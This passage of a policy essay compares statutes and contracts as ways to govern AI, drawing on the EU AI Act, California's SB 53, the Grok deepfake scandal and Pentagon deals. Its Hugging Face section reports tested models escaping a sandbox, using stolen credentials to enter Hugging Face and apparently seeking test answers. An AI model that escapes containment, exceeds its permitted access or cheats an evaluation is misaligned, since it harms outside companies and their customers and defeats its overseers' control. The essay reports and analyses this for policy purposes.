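| Maximum penalty | Usually 12 months' fees; indemnities uncapped | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
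| What the public can read | The standard terms, but not negotiated changes | Training summary | Safety framework and reports on new models | Safety framework |
| Enforceable from | Acceptance | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €300 million under the AI Act, but at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. A customer that pays Anthropic $5 million a year could in principle recover more than $1 million for a breach of contract, if it could prove the loss.

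Regardless of the size of the fine, statutes also protect a careful developer from losing customers to a competitor that refuses the rule, because they apply to both companies. Limits in a contract don't offer this protection, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon.

Anyone can read what a statute requires, whereas an exception to a usage policy that a bank negotiates may stay secret for as long as the contract lasts. But the public doesn't see everything that companies disclose under a statute. California's incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and developers give most of their AI Act documentation only to the authorities and to businesses that build on their models.

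### How much enforcement has there been?

The Commission can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. It has started by demanding documents. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, while Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients.

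On September 11 a spokesperson for the European Commission said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A private customer can stop using a model, but it can't take the model off the market for everyone else.

The Commission may find it hard to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which researchers and civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. A city that relies on a supplier's fact sheet has much the same problem, though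 the Commission at least has a legal right to check what developers tell it.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog group that accused OpenAI of violating the law in February 2026 could not seek one itself. The allegation concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

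### Delays and federal preemption

Legislators can postpone a statute before it takes effect. The EU published a regulation delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems nine days before they were due to start, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Most now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products start in August 2028.

A contract can impose a requirement before a statute does. A city that used the European Commission's model clauses in a 2026 purchase could require a risk management system before delivery, more than a year before the AI Act will require one. The supplier would have to comply for that city even if it offered nothing similar to its other customers.

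US state laws also risk federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law on its own, and SB 53 was still in force the following summer. Some members of Congress want more federal regulation, though. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

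Trump's order directed the officials drafting a proposed federal AI law not to override state rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. California could therefore lose SB 53 to such a law and still set terms for the chatbots it buys.

The courts give states more freedom as buyers than as regulators. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement on a construction project it was paying for. But in 1986 the Court had struck down a Wisconsin law that refused state business to companies with repeated labor violations, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already regulated. California's plans for vetting AI suppliers include both kinds of rule. Requiring a state chatbot to pass a bias test looks like ordinary purchasing, while suspending a supplier for privacy violations elsewhere is closer to the Wisconsin case.

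### The images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could alter photographs of real people, including children, by typing a short request to Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample.

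xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic images of real people and the sexualization of children, but it bound users, not xAI. Most of the people in the photographs had no contract with xAI that covered them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | X warns people who use Grok to make illegal content | Terms of service |
| January 9 | X limits image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers | Product change |
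| January 10–12 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; the UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation | Law |
| January 12 | Hegseth announces that Grok will run on Pentagon networks | Procurement |
| January 14 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | Product change |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | Law |

#### What buyers did

The Pentagon did not use its position as a customer to demand safeguards. It announced its plan for Grok during the scandal over Grok's images, and xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a month later. Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to stop federal agencies from using Grok. A federal buyer could have required a fix as a condition of purchase, even though its own employees were unlikely to make such images.

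Apple and Google had a different kind of influence, because X and Grok depended on their app stores. Three US senators asked the companies to enforce their store rules by removing both apps. Removal would have hurt xAI more quickly than a lawsuit. But Apple and Google earn money from popular apps, and no victim could force them to apply their rules.

#### What changed Grok

The ban in xAI's policy had been in place throughout but hadn't stopped Grok from making the images. X announced its block within days of the first national bans and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Legal pressure is therefore a more likely cause of the block than the policy, although public anger was also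 rising and may have been enough by itself.

The fix was incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a June 2026 investigation found Grok still hosted explicit deepfakes of famous women. xAI's August policy made the rule for users clearer by expressly banning "nudifying", but the lack of a clear rule had not been the problem in January.

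The official investigations were slow. Ofcom was still reporting on its case in October (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). The Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to the public. Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped prevent the scandal and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

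Another investigation under the same law suggests that a decision could take more than two and a half years. In April 2024, the European Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It reached only preliminary findings in December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and Meta can still contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

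#### The new European ban

The EU also wrote a new rule banning AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban. The Council, which represents member states' governments, first added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took effect on December 2, about 11 months after the scandal began.

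The ban applies to tools designed for such images. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that it also applies where the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Compliance therefore depends on what the developer did to its product, which xAI's acceptable use policy never addressed. Terms that tell users not to make such images are unlikely to be an adequate safety measure on their own.

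People in the photographs can also sue without a contract. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If Asato wins, the order could protect many people who have never used Grok. But each claimant has to fund the case and be willing to discuss the images in public.

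### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off their safety filters and ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The models escaped through a flaw they found in an internal service, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to the test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

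SB 53, a law written specifically for the most powerful AI models, did not require OpenAI to report one of the first public cases in which such models attacked another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Legislators had softened the bill after industry objections.

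European law may have a similar gap. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI about the break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three organizations, but that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty may be that the Act generally covers models on the market, and at least one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. In November the Commission was asking both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU.

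#### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

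OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

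California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total could depend more on how a court counts violations than on that rate. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

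OpenAI had changed some of its practices before the lawsuit. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to reassure investors as well as regulators.

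#### What could a contract have done?

Hugging Face might have a contract claim against OpenAI. OpenAI publishes open-weight models on the site, so it has probably accepted Hugging Face's terms. But a claim for unauthorized access would fit the facts better, since the agents used stolen credentials. The people whose datasets the agents opened have a contract with Hugging Face, not with OpenAI.

OpenAI's business customers were no better able to prevent the attack. Its standard promises to them mainly cover the service they buy and the data they put into it, not tests of unreleased models. A large bank could ask for more, such as isolated test systems, an outside audit and notice of any escape within 24 hours, but OpenAI couldn't have reported an escape it hadn't detected. The bank might also prefer a discount to a promise that mainly protects people outside the contract.

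The companies that supply OpenAI's computing power have more influence over its tests. A cloud provider could require proof that a test environment is sealed, and could cut off access to its computers if agents attack another network. Microsoft would be technically able to do this for work on its own cloud, but it would disrupt one of its largest customers, in which it also owns a stake. An insurer could set similar conditions at less risk to itself, because it could refuse to renew the policy.

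Hugging Face would have had to rely on someone else to enforce even a well-written clause. The parties could have named potential victims as third-party beneficiaries, but OpenAI would have had little reason to expose itself to claims from every company connected to the internet. California, by contrast, could sue on the public's behalf without anyone's agreement.

### Laws that work through contracts

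A legislature can require companies to put a rule into their contracts. California's AI Transparency Act covers makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and requires them to include a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems produce, so that software can identify the material as AI-generated. If such a company licenses its system to another business, the licence must require that business to keep the marker working.

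Suppose a developer licenses its image generator to a photo app, and the app's owner disables the marker. Once the developer knows, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. If it revokes the licence 30 days late, it could owe $150,000, at $5,000 a day. This penalty gives the developer a financial reason to act on a breach it might otherwise ignore because the app pays it. The state can also ask a court to stop the app's owner from using the system.

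The duty to revoke applies only when the developer knows about the breach, so a developer that never checks is less exposed. The duty will also work poorly for open-weight models, since revoking a licence doesn't delete the user's copy of the model. Legislators postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

The AI Act uses contracts to move information between companies. If a company builds a high-risk system with a component from a supplier, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. For example, a firm that makes software for screening job applicants may need a model's test results to check whether its own product discriminates. Without the law, a supplier might ignore a small firm's request for those results. The EU has postponed this duty, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027.

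Developers of general-purpose models must already give certain documentation to businesses that build on those models. The AI Office has also opened a channel where these businesses can report developers that break the rules, so they no longer have to choose between suing a supplier and putting up with the breach. They may still hesitate to report a company they depend on, although the AI Office has promised to keep reports confidential.

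#### Public promises

Consumer law can make a public statement enforceable even if no customer negotiated it. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and California is now applying the same idea to OpenAI's statements about safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its deceptive-practices law, along with other claims, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). These states don't have to show that OpenAI broke a contract.

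Under this approach, a company that publishes detailed safety promises gives a prosecutor more to use against it than one that publishes nothing. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. These developers still choose much of what they promise, as they do with an acceptable use policy, but they can't avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

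An attorney general can also negotiate directly with a company. California's Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's 2025 restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO. One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta could ask for terms that no ordinary customer could get, but only because OpenAI needed his approval to change its legal structure, and the agreement binds no other company.

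### Is regulation by contract inadequate?

The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the US has let agreements with individual companies decide questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons that belong to Congress and the courts. Statutes come with public debate and accountability, and they last longer than contracts. In March 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's chief executive announced changes to a military surveillance clause by posting an internal memo on X. Tillipman attributes those changes to public backlash rather than to any formal review.

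Much of her argument concerns how slowly contracts are enforced. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government generally has to keep working and seek a remedy later, usually money. If the Pentagon used a model for surveillance that its contract forbade, a ruling might come months or years afterwards. The "other transaction" agreements common in military AI don't automatically include even that process, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

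Ending the contract doesn't solve this, because by the time a supplier withdraws its model, the government has already done what the contract forbade. The supplier may not even be able to withdraw it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Tillipman also stresses who interprets a contract's wording. OpenAI's revised clause forbids only intentional domestic surveillance, so it may not cover records on Americans that the Pentagon collects incidentally. The clause also begins by referring to applicable laws, and she reads this as leaving the government to decide what those laws allow.

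Technical controls might stop a use before it happens, and Tillipman considers them potentially the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal. But she asks which takes precedence if a filter blocks a use that the "any lawful use" clause permits. The Pentagon's January strategy calls for models free of usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications, which suggests the Pentagon would expect OpenAI to change the filter.

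Others reached similar conclusions about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, which it says are governed by binding international treaties. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. People in other countries had no say in those negotiations, though they have little say in Congress either.

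#### The case for contracts

Contracts are faster to write and revise than statutes. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their surveillance wording within days, and GSA took about seven months to go from its first AI clause to a final one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. Models changed greatly in those five years. But the parties to a contract can remove a safeguard just as quickly, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their AGI clause.

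Contracts can also be more specific than statutes. The new European ban depends on whether a developer's safety measures were "reasonable and adequate", and courts may need years to settle what that means. Microsoft's copyright indemnity names the filters a customer must turn on. A hospital that buys a transcription tool can require a maximum error rate for its own patients' accents, which no legislature would write into a statute.

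In some areas, a contract is the only rule. The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. In the US, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is an internal policy that it can change without Congress. Rosen criticizes governing by contract but writes that companies such as Anthropic set limits on use because there were no clear institutional frameworks. Dropping those limits would not have made Congress more likely to act, and the Pentagon would have had one fewer restriction on surveillance in the meantime.

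Tillipman's critique therefore supports legislation more strongly than it supports suppliers giving up their limits. A statute would also need a way to detect violations. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Lawsuits to enforce a ban on AI surveillance could fail in the same way if the government kept the searches secret. Congress could avoid this by requiring independent inspection, which a supplier is unlikely to win in a contract.
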